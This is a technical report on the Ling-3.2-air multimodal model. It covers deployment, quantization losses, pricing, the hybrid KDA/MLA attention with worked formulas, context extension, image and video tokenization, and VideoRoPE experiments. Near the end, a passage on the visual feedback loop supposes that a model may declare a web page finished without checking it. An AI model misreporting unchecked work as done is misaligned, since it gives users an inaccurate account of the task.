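Other programs send requests to the running server over the network. The `enable_thinking` setting controls thinking mode, and one server can handle requests with thinking on or off. vLLM's developers measured about 160 tokens per second for a compressed Ling-3.0-flash on one H200. At that speed, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take just over a minute.

The command also turns on two parsers. One separates the model's reasoning from its answer, and the other converts tool calls into structured data that an agent program can use. According to SGLang's guide to the predecessor, the reasoning and answer arrive as a single piece of text without the reasoning parser. A carelessly written application could then show all of it to a customer.

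The recommended temperature is 1.0, the same as for the predecessor but higher than the 0.6 that inclusionAI recommends for the text-only Ling-3.0-flash. A team that switches from Ling-3.0-flash and keeps its old settings would get less varied answers than Ant intended. The difference in temperature also matters if the team wants to compare results.

### Quantization and quality

Quantization means storing weights with fewer bits. The usual 16-bit format is BF16. Ant's files use an FP8 format with one bit for the sign, four for the number's approximate size and three for its digits. Eight bits can represent at most 256 different values, so weights that differed slightly in training can end up identical. Each block of weights has a scaling factor that fits those values to the block's range.

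A four-bit format has only 16 values. INT4 spaces them evenly, while FP4 puts them closer together near zero, where most weights are. Ant published the predecessor in both formats, but used them only for the selectable experts. These make up nearly all of the model, so keeping attention and the other parts at higher precision adds little to its size.

vLLM lists the INT4 version of Ling-3.0-flash at 77 GB. Ling-3.2-air, quantized the same way, would take up about 78 GB, including its vision encoder at 16 bits. That would fit on one H200 or on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop machine whose 128 GB of memory is too small for the eight-bit version.

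inclusionAI measured the loss of quality on four tests of Ling-3.0-flash:

| Test | 16 bits (BF16) | 8 bits (FP8) | 4 bits (INT4) | 4 bits (FP4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.97 | 84.00 | 83.65 | 82.42 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 73.40 | 73.40 | 72.20 | 72.33 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 41.24 | 40.37 | 39.35 | 39.79 |
| ArcPrize (abstract puzzles) | 68.75 | 67.18 | 67.56 | 64.16 |

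On average, FP8 lowers scores by 0.9 points, INT4 by 1.4 and FP4 by 2.4. Many of the individual differences are too small to mean much. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so one point is about two questions. The largest drop is 4.6 points, for FP4 on the puzzles. FP4 may do worse overall because Ant's FP4 version of the predecessor also rounds intermediate results to eight bits, while INT4 leaves them at 16.

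These results are encouraging for Ling-3.2-air, which has the same language network. But none of the four tests involves images or long tasks that use tools. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and one wrong figure early on can make all the later steps wrong, so a model that loses one point on short questions could lose more on an office task. Anyone planning to use a four-bit version this way should test it on their own tasks first.

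Unofficial versions need more caution, because their makers often test them only lightly. r0b0tlab compressed the predecessor from 249.7 GB to 72.6 GB and reports 183 correct answers out of 200 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and eight out of eight on simple image checks. These results confirm that the compressed model works, but r0b0tlab gives no scores for the original on the same questions, so readers cannot tell how much quality was lost.

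### Prices and speed

No price for Ling-3.2-air as a hosted service had been found by early December. Its predecessor's price is the best available guide, since the two models take almost the same computation to run. ModelIndex.ai's *Ling 3.0 Tiny API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed the predecessor on 5 November at $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens. At those prices, an agent that reads 2 million tokens and writes 50,000 during a task would cost about 13 cents.

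At that level, self-hosting is unlikely to save money. In vLLM's test of the INT4 version of Ling-3.0-flash, one H200 produced 973 tokens per second for 16 simultaneous requests, or 3.5 million tokens an hour. The same output would cost 63 cents at the predecessor's hosted price, and renting an H200 for an hour has generally cost several times as much. A busier server would lower the cost per token, and the comparison leaves out input tokens, which agents use in large numbers. Still, for most organisations, privacy and control are stronger reasons than cost to run Ling-3.2-air themselves.

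The published speeds are also for related models rather than Ling-3.2-air itself. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests and ranks AI models, reports on its *InclusionAI* page that Ling-3.0-flash takes an average of 7.8 seconds to produce the first token of an answer, including any reasoning beforehand. The much larger Ling-3.1-flash takes 45.6 seconds. Ling-3.2-air should produce tokens about as fast as Ling-3.0-flash on the same hardware, but users would wait longer for an answer if it reasons at greater length.

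## Attention: how the model handles 256,000 tokens

Attention, the half of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, requires more computation as the text gets longer. In Ling-3.2-air, 35 of the 42 layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which condenses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. The other seven use gated multi-head latent attention (gated MLA), which compares each token with all the earlier ones and can therefore find an exact detail from far back.

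### Standard attention

In standard attention, a layer computes three lists of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query describes what to look for in the earlier text, the key describes what a token has to offer, and the value is the information it passes on. For each new token, the layer then does the following:

1. It multiplies the token's query by the key of every token so far, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives one score for each of those tokens.
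2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.
3. The layer adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight.

As a formula, with q, k and v for query, key and value, and d for the length of a key:

output_t = Σᵢ softmax(q_t·kᵢ / √d) vᵢ

A layer does this several times in parallel, in separate "heads" with their own queries, keys and values. Ling-3.2-air has 32 heads per layer.

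The first token needs one comparison, the second two, and so on, so the total grows with the square of the length. Doubling a text from 131,072 to 262,144 tokens raises the number of comparisons per head from 8.6 billion to 34 billion.

Attention also uses a lot of memory. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software keeps them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again for every new token. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) gives the size of this cache as 2 × tokens × heads × numbers per head. With 32 heads of 128 numbers each, the cache holds 8,192 numbers per token in every layer. At 16 bits per number, a full window of 262,144 tokens would take up 4 GiB per layer, or 168 GiB for 42 layers, compared with 120 GiB for the weights of Ling-3.2-air.

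### Linear attention

Softmax is the reason for the cache. It compares the scores of all tokens with one another, so the layer needs every key again each time there is a new query. Without softmax, the output is a plain sum, and the terms can be regrouped:

Σᵢ (q_t·kᵢ) vᵢ = (Σᵢ kᵢ vᵢᵀ)ᵀ q_t

The sum in brackets on the right does not involve the query. A layer can therefore keep it as a single matrix S, update it with each token and discard the token's key and value:

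S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ, with output S_tᵀ q_t

The product k vᵀ multiplies every number in the key by every number in the value, so a key and a value of 128 numbers each give a 128-by-128 matrix. The matrix stays that size however long the text gets, so processing the 200,000th token takes no more computation than processing the tenth.

The matrix S works like a lookup table. Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each, and a document gives a price and a March deadline. The deadline has the key (1, 0) and the value (4, 1), which represents March. The price has the key (0, 1) and the value (6, 2). After both updates, the first row of S is (4, 1) and the second is (6, 2). A query of (1, 0) returns the first row, the value for March.

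If the document later moves the deadline to June, whose value is (2, 5), the layer adds this to the first row and gets (6, 6), which matches neither March nor June. Over a long text, the memory fills up with such mixtures.

### Kimi Delta Attention

KDA comes from Moonshot AI, where Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, built it from two improvements to this simple memory. The first, an older method called the delta rule, looks up what the memory currently returns for a key and writes only the difference from the new value:

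S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t k_t (v_t − S_{t−1}ᵀ k_t)ᵀ

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference to write. With β = 1 the first row in the example becomes (2, 5), the correct value for June. With β = 0.5 it moves halfway, to (3, 3).

The second improvement is forgetting. Much of what a memory holds never gets a correction but stops being useful, such as the details of a finished step in an agent's task. An earlier method, Gated DeltaNet, shrinks a head's whole memory by one factor at each token. KDA has a separate factor for each row, also called a channel. The full update is:

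S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) Diag(α_t) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

output_t = S_tᵀ q_t

Diag(α_t) is a matrix with the forgetting factors on its diagonal, and it multiplies each row of the memory by its own factor. The bracket, in which I is the identity matrix, then removes what the memory holds under the current key, and the last term writes the new value. In the example, with β = 1 and factors of 1 and 0.5:

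| Step | First row (deadline) | Second row (price) |
|---|---|---|
| Old memory | (4, 1) | (6, 2) |
| Multiply the rows by α = (1, 0.5) | (4, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Remove what is under k = (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Write v = (2, 5) | (2, 5) | (3, 1) |

The deadline is now June, and the price has faded to half its strength. To fade the price, Gated DeltaNet would have had to apply the same factor to the deadline.

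The layer computes α and β from each token with small learned functions, so training determines what the memory keeps. *Super Apriel* (2026), a paper on a model that can switch between several kinds of attention, describes how separate factors let some channels hold facts for a long time while others change quickly.

The factor must be very close to 1 to hold a fact for a long time, because the losses compound. A factor of 0.99 leaves 37% after 100 tokens. To keep half of something across Ling-3.2-air's whole 256,000-token window, the factor has to average 0.999997. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) derives from the formula that an untrained KDA layer mostly retains recent tokens, so the model has to learn to retain older ones.

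Ant changed Moonshot's forgetting function slightly by adding a lower limit, which prometheusAIR documents in *Ling 3.0 flash GGUF*, a conversion of the text-only relative for the program llama.cpp. The limit works out to a factor of e⁻⁵, so even the strongest forgetting leaves 0.7% of a row after one token.

Independent evidence suggests that the separate factors help. The developers of another hybrid model replaced Gated DeltaNet with KDA in test models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that this raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points and the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by 5 points.

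KDA also saves a great deal of computation. When it reads a prompt, the software processes tokens in chunks, 64 at a time in the Kimi Linear paper, because GPUs are slow at long chains of small steps. By the formulas of Zhang and colleagues, reading T tokens takes this many operations per head, with d for the head size and C for the chunk size:

KDA: 6Td² + 3TCd + TC²

Full attention: 2T²d

With d = 128 and C = 64, KDA starts to need less computation than the other method at about 500 tokens. At 262,144 tokens, it needs about 1/530 as much.

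### Latent attention and output gates

The seven remaining layers keep a compressed record of every token, using latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in 2024. Developers had previously shrunk the cache by letting several heads share the same keys and values, but this did not match the performance of standard attention, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

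According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a latent attention layer multiplies each token's list of numbers by a matrix to produce a much shorter list, the latent vector. Two more matrices can expand this vector into the keys and values of all the heads. For each token, the cache holds only the latent vector and one small extra key that records the token's position.

The layer does not even have to expand the keys. If W is the matrix that turns a latent vector c into a key, then

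q·(Wc) = (Wᵀq)·c

The layer can thus convert the query once and compare it directly with the stored vectors. The computation still grows with the square of the length, because the layer scores each token against every earlier one.

"Gated" means the layer multiplies its output by numbers between 0 and 1, which it computes from the current token. Softmax weights always add up to one, so a head outputs a mixture of values even when nothing in the text is relevant. The gate can reduce that mixture to almost zero.

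KDA has output gates too. In Ling-3.0-flash, prometheusAIR found one gate value per channel in the KDA layers, 4,096 in all, but only one per head in the MLA layers. The gates seem to make a modest difference. When Zhang and colleagues removed the KDA gate from a small model, its perplexity rose from 5.65 to 5.67. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better. A value of 5.65 is equivalent to choosing among 5.65 equally likely tokens.

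### Why seven layers keep full attention

A memory of fixed size can't keep everything exactly. The two keys in the example were perpendicular, so neither interfered with the other. Keys of two numbers allow only two mutually perpendicular directions, and keys of 128 numbers allow 128. If a layer stores more keys than that, some of them overlap. For example, if a value is stored under the key (0.6, 0.8), a query of (1, 0) also returns 60% of that value, mixed with the value the query was meant to find.

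The 32 heads of a KDA layer together hold 32 × 128 × 128 = 524,288 numbers, or two per token at 262,144 tokens. That is enough to keep the general meaning of a long contract, but not every clause number and amount.

Zhang and colleagues tested recall with small two-layer models. The tasks were to repeat a random sequence in reverse, look up several values from a list of pairs, and keep track of 64 stacks of items. KDA was more accurate than Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2 at lengths from 256 to 2,048 tokens. Mamba2, an older method without the delta rule, failed all three tasks. The team still added full attention to Kimi Linear because retrieval from long texts remained the main weakness of purely linear models.

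Ling-3.0-flash has 35 KDA layers and 7 MLA layers, with one MLA layer after every five KDA layers, so the last layer is an MLA layer. Local Model Watch lists the same number of each for Ling-3.2-air, so the order is presumably the same.

The two kinds of layer seem to work together on recall. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrid models, full attention layers look up the information, while linear attention layers carry the target of the search and build the representation from which the query comes. The study did not examine a Ling model, but if Ling-3.2-air works the same way, its KDA layers help determine what the next MLA layer looks up.

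### The Kimi Linear experiments

The main evidence for the combination is a comparison in the Kimi Linear paper. Zhang and colleagues used the same training recipe for models with different attention, each with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. One model used only MLA. The others had three linear layers for every MLA layer, with either Gated DeltaNet or KDA as the linear part. The team also trained a version of the KDA hybrid with rotary position encoding, a common way to represent token order in full attention. The standard KDA hybrid omits this encoding from its MLA layers and relies on KDA to track token order.

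On short texts, the KDA hybrid usually did best. It scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, for instance, compared with 47.2 for the model with only MLA. The results on long texts were more mixed:

| Test at 128K tokens | MLA only | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | KDA hybrid | KDA hybrid, rotary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER (finding and combining details) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 | 78.8 |
| MRCR (telling similar passages apart) | 22.6 | 23.9 | 29.6 | 22.0 |
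| RepoQA (finding a function in code) | 63.0 | 63.0 | 68.5 | 66.5 |
| LongBench v2 (questions on long documents) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 | 35.4 |
| Frames (combining several sources) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Average of all eight tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 | 51.8 |

The paper's abstract overstates the results by putting Kimi Linear ahead on every task. The model with only MLA did better on LongBench v2, Frames and one of two code tests that the table above leaves out. Still, it is impressive that a model with full attention in a quarter of its layers matched or beat one with full attention in all of them.

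The last column is the most relevant to Ling-3.2-air, because Ant's models also use rotary positions in their MLA layers. The model in that column scored slightly lower on average than the model with only MLA. Moonshot's results are therefore good evidence that Ant's design loses little quality, but not that it improves on full attention.

The hybrid was also faster. With a context of one million tokens, it took 1.84 milliseconds per new token, compared with 11.48 for the model with only MLA. Much of that sixfold gain came from its smaller cache, which leaves room to serve more requests at once. For a single request, the hybrid was a little over twice as fast.

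Moonshot has since used the method in its largest model, Kimi K3. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes the model as essentially Kimi Linear scaled up from 48 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters.

### Is one layer in six enough?

Ant uses fewer full-attention layers than Moonshot, one in six instead of one in four. To choose their ratio, Zhang and colleagues trained small models of 16 layers with different mixtures:

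| KDA layers per MLA layer | Perplexity on training text | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (MLA only) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

They did not try a ratio of five to one, perhaps because 16 layers don't divide evenly into groups of six. Judging by the neighbouring ratios in the table, its result would have been between 5.65 and 5.70, which differ by less than 1%.

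However, these models were trained on texts of only 4,096 tokens, and perplexity is a poor measure of recall. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) measured language modelling and recall separately for several kinds of linear attention. The share of full-attention layers made almost no difference to general language modelling, but it did affect recall. Purely linear models scored between about 0.1 and 0.35 on RULER, compared with 0.42 for full attention, and most hybrids needed a ratio of about three to one to come close to that.

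On this evidence, Ant's ratio should not harm ordinary writing but could reduce accuracy somewhat when a task depends on details scattered through a long text. The study reports its best results for methods other than KDA, and a higher ratio may work with a better memory. The small Ling-3.0-tiny uses a ratio of three to one, while Ling-2.6-flash had seven layers of an older linear method for each MLA layer. Ant has not explained these choices.

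### The cache at 262,144 tokens

The size of the latent vector in Ling-3.2-air is not among the published figures. The calculation here assumes 512 numbers plus 64 for the position key, or 576 per token. A smaller Ling 3 model has these sizes in *0007 ling3 config extension*, a developer's plan for supporting the family in the training software MaxText. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, the seven MLA layers need:

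262,144 tokens × 576 numbers × 2 bytes × 7 layers ≈ 2.11 billion bytes, or 1.97 GiB

prometheusAIR reports exactly 1.97 GiB for Ling-3.0-flash, so the assumption is almost certainly right for that model. vLLM provides a second check. On a set of AMD GPUs, its developers had 105.15 GiB free for the cache and calculated that this would hold 52.38 requests of full length, or about 2.01 GiB each.

| Attention | Layers with a cache | Cache at 262,144 tokens |
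|---|---|---|
| Standard, in every layer | 42 | 168 GiB |
| Latent, in every layer | 42 | 11.8 GiB |
| Latent, in one layer of six | 7 | 1.97 GiB |

Latent compression therefore saves more memory than KDA does, but KDA also lets more people share a server. With latent attention in all 42 layers, the same AMD machine would have room for about nine full-length requests instead of 52.

The KDA memories add 37 MB at 16 bits per number, or twice that at 32 bits, however long the text is. They are the larger part of the total for short texts, because a KDA layer takes up more space than an MLA layer until the text reaches about 910 tokens.

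A small cache also speeds up text generation, because the GPU has to read it for every new token. At 256,000 tokens, the GPU reads about 2 GB of cache each time, plus more than 5 GB of active weights at eight bits. A cache for 42 layers would be almost 13 GB, and each token would take much longer.

KDA has a drawback for agents. A server can cut a key-value cache back to any earlier point, which helps when many requests begin with the same instructions or an agent returns to an earlier step. It cannot undo updates to a KDA memory this way, so the software has to save copies of the memory at intervals and resume from the nearest earlier one.

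### From 131,072 to 262,144 tokens

The predecessor, Ling-3.0-flash-VL, has a native context window of 131,072 tokens, half of what Ant advertises. SGLang's launch commands double it with a method called YaRN.

The limit comes from the rotary positions in the MLA layers. Before comparing a query with a key, the layer groups the numbers in each into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens. Each pair rotates at its own speed. The layer uses the fast pairs to distinguish neighbouring tokens and the slow ones to distinguish distant parts of a text.

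With the predecessor's settings, the fastest of the 32 pairs turns by about 57 degrees per token. Over 131,072 tokens, the slowest turns by only two degrees, and eleven pairs do not complete a single turn. These slow pairs cause problems when the text is longer than in training, because they reach angles that the model has never encountered. The method in *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) addresses this failure.

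With a factor of 2, YaRN halves the speed of the slow pairs, so they reach the same angle at token 262,144 that they used to reach at token 131,072. The fast pairs stay as they are, because halving their speed would blur the order of neighbouring words, and the pairs in between are slowed less. With YaRN's usual thresholds, 14 pairs are unchanged, 11 run at half speed and seven are in between. YaRN also adjusts how strongly attention concentrates on the highest scores, and it adds no parameters. In Ling models it affects only the seven MLA layers, since KDA has no rotary positions to stretch. Moonshot avoided the problem by leaving rotary positions out of Kimi Linear.

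It is unclear how much the Ling models depend on YaRN. SGLang lists 128K tokens as the native window of Ling-3.0-flash too, but prometheusAIR thinks this is too low, because inclusionAI describes training that went from 8K to 32K and then to 256K tokens. Both could be right if Ant used YaRN during the last stage of training.

The Ling-3.2-air launch command reproduced by Local Model Watch sets a context length of 262,144 tokens but contains no YaRN settings. It also omits the option that lets SGLang exceed a model's listed window, which was necessary for the predecessor. The most likely explanation is that the new model's configuration file lists the full length. That file could still contain YaRN settings, or Ant could have trained the model further on long texts.

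### Tests on long texts

None of the published results for Ling-3.2-air comes from a test designed to measure long-context ability. Long agent tasks test this ability to some extent, but the model may fail them for reasons unrelated to the length of the text.

The closest evidence again comes from Ling-3.0-flash. prometheusAIR hid a piece of information at different depths in texts of up to 247,583 tokens, and compressed versions of the model found it every time. One of these versions took about two minutes to read a prompt of 235,000 tokens on a single 96 GB GPU.

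Such searches are among the easier uses of a long context, because the target stands out and one full-attention layer may be enough to find it. Comparing clauses from different parts of a contract is harder. prometheusAIR tested the model on 20 questions that required several steps of reasoning, but only at about 111,000 tokens, less than half the window.

Even with YaRN, performance on harder tasks can drop sharply when texts are longer than those in training. In one comparison from *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), the score of a model with ordinary YaRN training fell from 89.1 to 44.1 as the texts grew longer. When the position settings were varied during training, the score fell less, from 96.0 to 68.8. If Ant did train on texts of 256K tokens, Ling-3.2-air should be less affected. Even so, a company that wants to give it whole case files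 should first test it on questions whose answers depend on several pages that are far apart.

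## How images and video enter the model

Ling-3.2-air uses two small networks, a vision encoder and a projector, to convert images and video into tokens, which the language model then processes in the same 42 layers as text. It has the same design as its predecessor, Ling-3.0-flash-VL, whose sizes and settings are better documented.

### From a screenshot to tokens

Suppose a user sends a screenshot of a sign-up page, 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, and asks the model to rebuild the page in code. With the predecessor's settings, which SGLang gives in its guide, the image goes through these steps:

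1. The software adjusts the image so that blocks of 32 by 32 pixels fit evenly, in this case probably to 1,280 by 704.
2. It cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 80 across and 44 down, for a total of 3,520. Each patch is a list of 768 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel.
3. The vision encoder, a transformer with 27 layers, turns each patch into a list of features. Its attention layers pass information between patches, so the features of a patch with half a letter in it can also reflect the rest of the word.
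4. The encoder merges each square of four neighbouring patches into one, leaving 40 × 22 = 880.
5. The projector, a network of two layers, converts each merged patch into 2,560 numbers, the length the language model uses for a text token.

Leaving out constant terms, the projector's formula is as follows, with v for the features of a merged patch, W₁ and W₂ for two learned matrices and f for a simple nonlinear function:

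image token = W₂ f(W₁ v)

A text token gets its 2,560 numbers from the input table, while an image token gets them from the projector and has no entry in the vocabulary. The software inserts the 880 image tokens where the image belongs in the request, and the language layers then process everything in order. The KDA layers write the image tokens into their fixed-size memories, while the seven MLA layers keep a compressed record of each one, about 7 MB for the whole screenshot. When the model later writes the code for a button, the MLA layers can use their records of the part of the image that contains it.

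Image and text tokens apparently use the same 512 experts. No description of the Ling models mentions separate routers for different kinds of input, like those in *Ming-Omni*.

The encoder has only 0.4 billion parameters, but it uses all of them on every patch, and there are four times as many patches as image tokens. At two operations per parameter, it needs about 2.8 trillion operations for the screenshot, compared with 9.7 trillion for the language model. (Neither figure includes the comparisons in the attention layers.)

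### How many tokens an image uses

The sign-up page takes up as much of the context window as about 660 English words. A full-HD screenshot (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) uses about 2,000 tokens. Ant calls the encoder "arbitrary-resolution" because it accepts images of different sizes instead of resizing them all to the same square, so larger images use more tokens.

The software shrinks any image above the limit of 4,194,304 pixels, or about 4,100 tokens. A 4K screenshot has almost twice that many pixels, so it would shrink from 3,840 by 2,160 to roughly 2,730 by 1,536, making every letter almost 30% smaller. If the small text matters, it is better to send the relevant part of the screen as a separate image.

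An agent that takes a screenshot after every click fills the context window quickly. The window of 262,144 tokens holds just under 300 screenshots the size of the sign-up page, or 64 of the largest size, with no room for anything else.

### Video as pairs of frames

For video, the software samples frames at intervals and combines them in pairs before cutting them into patches. Each token covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels in two successive sampled frames, which halves the number of tokens. SGLang's sample clip uses 4,224 tokens.

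Video at two frames per second and 1,280 by 720 pixels would use 880 tokens per second and fill the context window in about five minutes. Halving the width and height would extend that to about 20 minutes. Longer recordings need fewer frames per second or smaller frames, and anything that happens between two frames is lost.

Ant's hosted service has much stricter limits. Ant Ling's developer guide, *Multimodal Understanding*, limits each request to one clip of up to 30 seconds, sampled at two frames per second, with a maximum of 32 frames. A clip reaches that maximum after 16 seconds, and the guide does not explain whether the service spaces frames further apart in longer clips or ignores the remaining footage. The limits apply to Ling-3.0-flash-VL and Ling-3.2-flash. The guide does not list Ling-3.2-air, and people who run that model themselves can set their own limits.

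### VideoRoPE: positions in time and space

The MLA layers record a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key, some pairs faster than others. This works well for text, which has a single order, but an image has two dimensions and a video also has time. If the software numbered the tokens of the sign-up page row by row, a label and the field directly below it would be 40 positions apart, and the same spot in the next pair of video frames would be 880 positions away.

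Ant uses VideoRoPE, which gives each token three coordinates, one for time and two for horizontal and vertical position. *VideoRoPE* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method to improve on M-RoPE, which Alibaba's Qwen2-VL model uses. M-RoPE also has three coordinates, but it uses the fastest 16 of 64 pairs for time. Fast pairs soon return to the same angle, so frames that are far apart can look almost identical to the attention layer. VideoRoPE uses the slowest 16 pairs for time and alternates the other 48 between the horizontal and vertical directions.

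The Ling models have 32 such pairs, and Ant has not published how it divides them. If it keeps the paper's proportions, the slowest eight pairs encode time. With the predecessor's settings, none of those eight completes a full turn within 131,072 positions, while the eight fastest pairs complete one every 6 to about 190 positions.

VideoRoPE also changes how the positions are counted. A text token at position p has the coordinates (p, p, p), so text works as before. For a video that starts after s text tokens, the token in column w and row h of frame n has these coordinates:

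time = s + δn

horizontal = s + δn + w − W/2

vertical = s + δn + h − H/2

W and H are the width and height of the frame in tokens, and δ sets the distance between frames. With 100 tokens of text before the video, δ = 2 and frames of 40 by 22 tokens, the centre of frame 5 is at (110, 110, 110) and its top left corner is at (110, 90, 99). The centres of the frames continue the line of the text, and the other tokens in each frame are spread around its centre.

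Video therefore uses up positions slowly. Sixteen such frames contain 14,080 tokens, but the text after them resumes only 32 positions later. This helps keep the rotation angles within the range used in training, but it does not save memory or computation, which still depend on the number of tokens.

### The VideoRoPE experiments

Wei and colleagues combined Qwen2-VL's vision encoder with the text model Qwen2-7B and trained copies of this model with different position methods. The training data was about 1.3 million questions and answers about videos of up to three minutes. Training used contexts of 8,192 tokens, but the tests went up to 64,000, so they mainly measured how well each method works on videos longer than those in training.

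| Test | Ordinary rotary positions | M-RoPE | VideoRoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one inserted image in a long video | 31.8 | 78.7 | 91.1 |
| The same, with similar images as distractors | 30.2 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| LongVideoBench (questions on long videos), 64K tokens | 54.0 | 54.4 | 57.3 |
| MLVU (questions on long videos), 64K tokens | 62.0 | 61.1 | 65.6 |
| Video-MME (questions on short and long videos), 64K tokens | 58.3 | 59.7 | 61.3 |

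VideoRoPE did best on all five, with a large lead in finding images and a smaller one in answering questions. It also scored 46.2 on a test of whether models invent things about a video, compared with 34.3 for M-RoPE. Its lead was less consistent at shorter lengths. Across the twelve combinations of three question tests and four lengths, an older method was ahead in three, by about half a point at most.

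The results don't fully support Wei and colleagues' argument that lookalike distractors easily mislead M-RoPE because of its fast time pairs. The distractors lowered the scores of M-RoPE and VideoRoPE by the same amount, 4 points. VideoRoPE is better at finding images, but in these averages it is no more resistant to distractors.

The team also added the changes one at a time. Arranging the frames along the line of the text lowered the LongVideoBench score at 64K tokens from 54.4 to 53.6. Using the slow pairs for time then raised it to 55.6, and adjusting the distance between frames raised it to 57.3.

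It is unclear how much of this benefit carries over to Ling-3.2-air, because Qwen2-7B uses rotary positions in every layer, while the Ling models use them only in the seven MLA layers. The 35 KDA layers receive the image tokens one after another and have to learn from the order which ones are neighbours. There are also other ways to fix M-RoPE, and Alibaba kept an improved version for its next generation of models, according to *Qwen3 VL技术报告英中对照版* (2025), a bilingual edition of the Qwen3-VL technical report.

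### What "native multimodal" means

Ant Group uses "native multimodal" to mean that a model was trained on text, images and video together, so that the language network itself learned from all of them. The company describes the predecessor as combining vision and language "at the architectural level", without "external vision modules".

The simplest alternative is to have a separate program describe the image in words and give the language model only the description. If the description leaves out the colour of the sign-up button, the language model cannot recover it.

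Developers can also attach an encoder to a finished text model. They freeze the language model's weights and train only the new parts until the projector produces image tokens that the language model can use. Because its weights don't change, the language model handles text-only questions as it did before. Joint training does change those weights, so it can improve or worsen the model's text ability.

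The predecessor has a separate encoder and a projector, just like a model with an attached encoder, so a diagram of the parts does not show which method a developer used. If the predecessor is native, it is because of how Ant trained it.

Some developers use the term "natively multimodal" more strictly. When Google introduced Gemini in 2023, it described the model this way because pre-training had included several kinds of data from the start. Ling-3.0-flash-VL does not seem to meet that standard, because Ant built it on the text model Ling-3.0-flash. Ant may have started visual training from an unfinished checkpoint before releasing the text model, but the language network would still have learned from text first.

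"Native" is therefore a fair description if it means joint training at a later stage, but misleading if readers take it to mean training on images from the beginning. The same goes for Ling-3.2-air, which inherits the design. Outsiders could partly check this by comparing the public weights of Ling-3.0-flash and Ling-3.0-flash-VL. The language weights would be identical if Ant only attached an encoder and would differ if it trained the language network further, but the comparison would not show how much of that training involved images.

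### Did learning from images improve the model's text ability?

Ant told DoNews in September that joint training on visual information had improved the model's text ability. It cited the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. On version 4.1.1 of the index, Ling-3.0-flash scored 38 and Ling-3.0-flash-VL scored 42.

The idea is plausible because charts, diagrams and software screenshots contain information that people rarely write out in full. A model that has learned how a spreadsheet looks might reason better about one it gets as text. Alibaba similarly reports that Qwen3-VL did better on text than comparable text-only models in several cases.

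But the two Ling models differ in more than their ability to handle images. Ling-3.0-flash-VL also had additional training, and extra text, better examples or more practice with tools could equally have raised its score. Further training can raise scores a lot. IT之家 reports that Ling-3.2-air, the next model in the family, more than doubled its predecessor's score on one coding test without any new kind of input.

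To isolate the effect of images, Ant would have to train two copies of the same checkpoint for equally long, one on text alone and one on text with images, and compare them on text tests. It has not published such an experiment, and the Ant Ling blog has no post on how it trained the vision model. For now, the four points are weak evidence that the images caused the improvement, but good evidence that adding vision did not damage the model's general ability, which is a risk when developers retrain a finished text model.

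### The loop of observing, acting, verifying and correcting

Ant promotes the predecessor's "visual feedback" loop, in which the model observes, acts, verifies the result and corrects it. For the sign-up page, the loop works like this:

1. **Observe.** The model receives the screenshot and works out the layout: a heading, two fields and a button.
2. **Act.** It writes the code for the page. The software around it opens the code in a browser and takes a picture of the result.
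3. **Verify.** The new picture enters the context as another 880 tokens, and the model compares it with the original. Perhaps the button is too low and the heading is in the wrong font.
4. **Correct.** The model changes the code, the browser renders the page again, and the model makes another comparison.

Without the loop, the model would have to predict from the code alone how a browser would draw the page. A small spacing mistake can push half the page out of place, which is much easier to see in a picture than in code.

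Nothing in the network is specific to this loop, so the model has to learn during training to ask for a picture and act on what it shows. *The Value of Multimodal Models* (2026), an essay on the blog yage.ai, notes that another developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, presented eight examples for its GLM-5.3-Flash model in August that all followed the same sequence of rendering, looking and fixing. The essay argues that the value of such models lies in choosing to look. A model that can read images well may still declare a page finished without checking it.

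The main weakness is that the same model does the work and checks it. If it misreads a price of $38 in the original as $33, it writes $33, and it may misread the original again when it compares the two pictures and find no difference. It may also miss very small errors, since a shift of two pixels only slightly changes a 32-pixel block. A tool that compares the two pictures pixel by pixel would catch both kinds of error.

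The loop also suits some of Ant's examples better than others. An agent that clicks "Save" can look for the confirmation message. When the model interprets a medical report, another of Ant's examples, it can reread the report or compare it with other documents, but it has nothing to render that would show whether its interpretation is right.

### No audio input or image output

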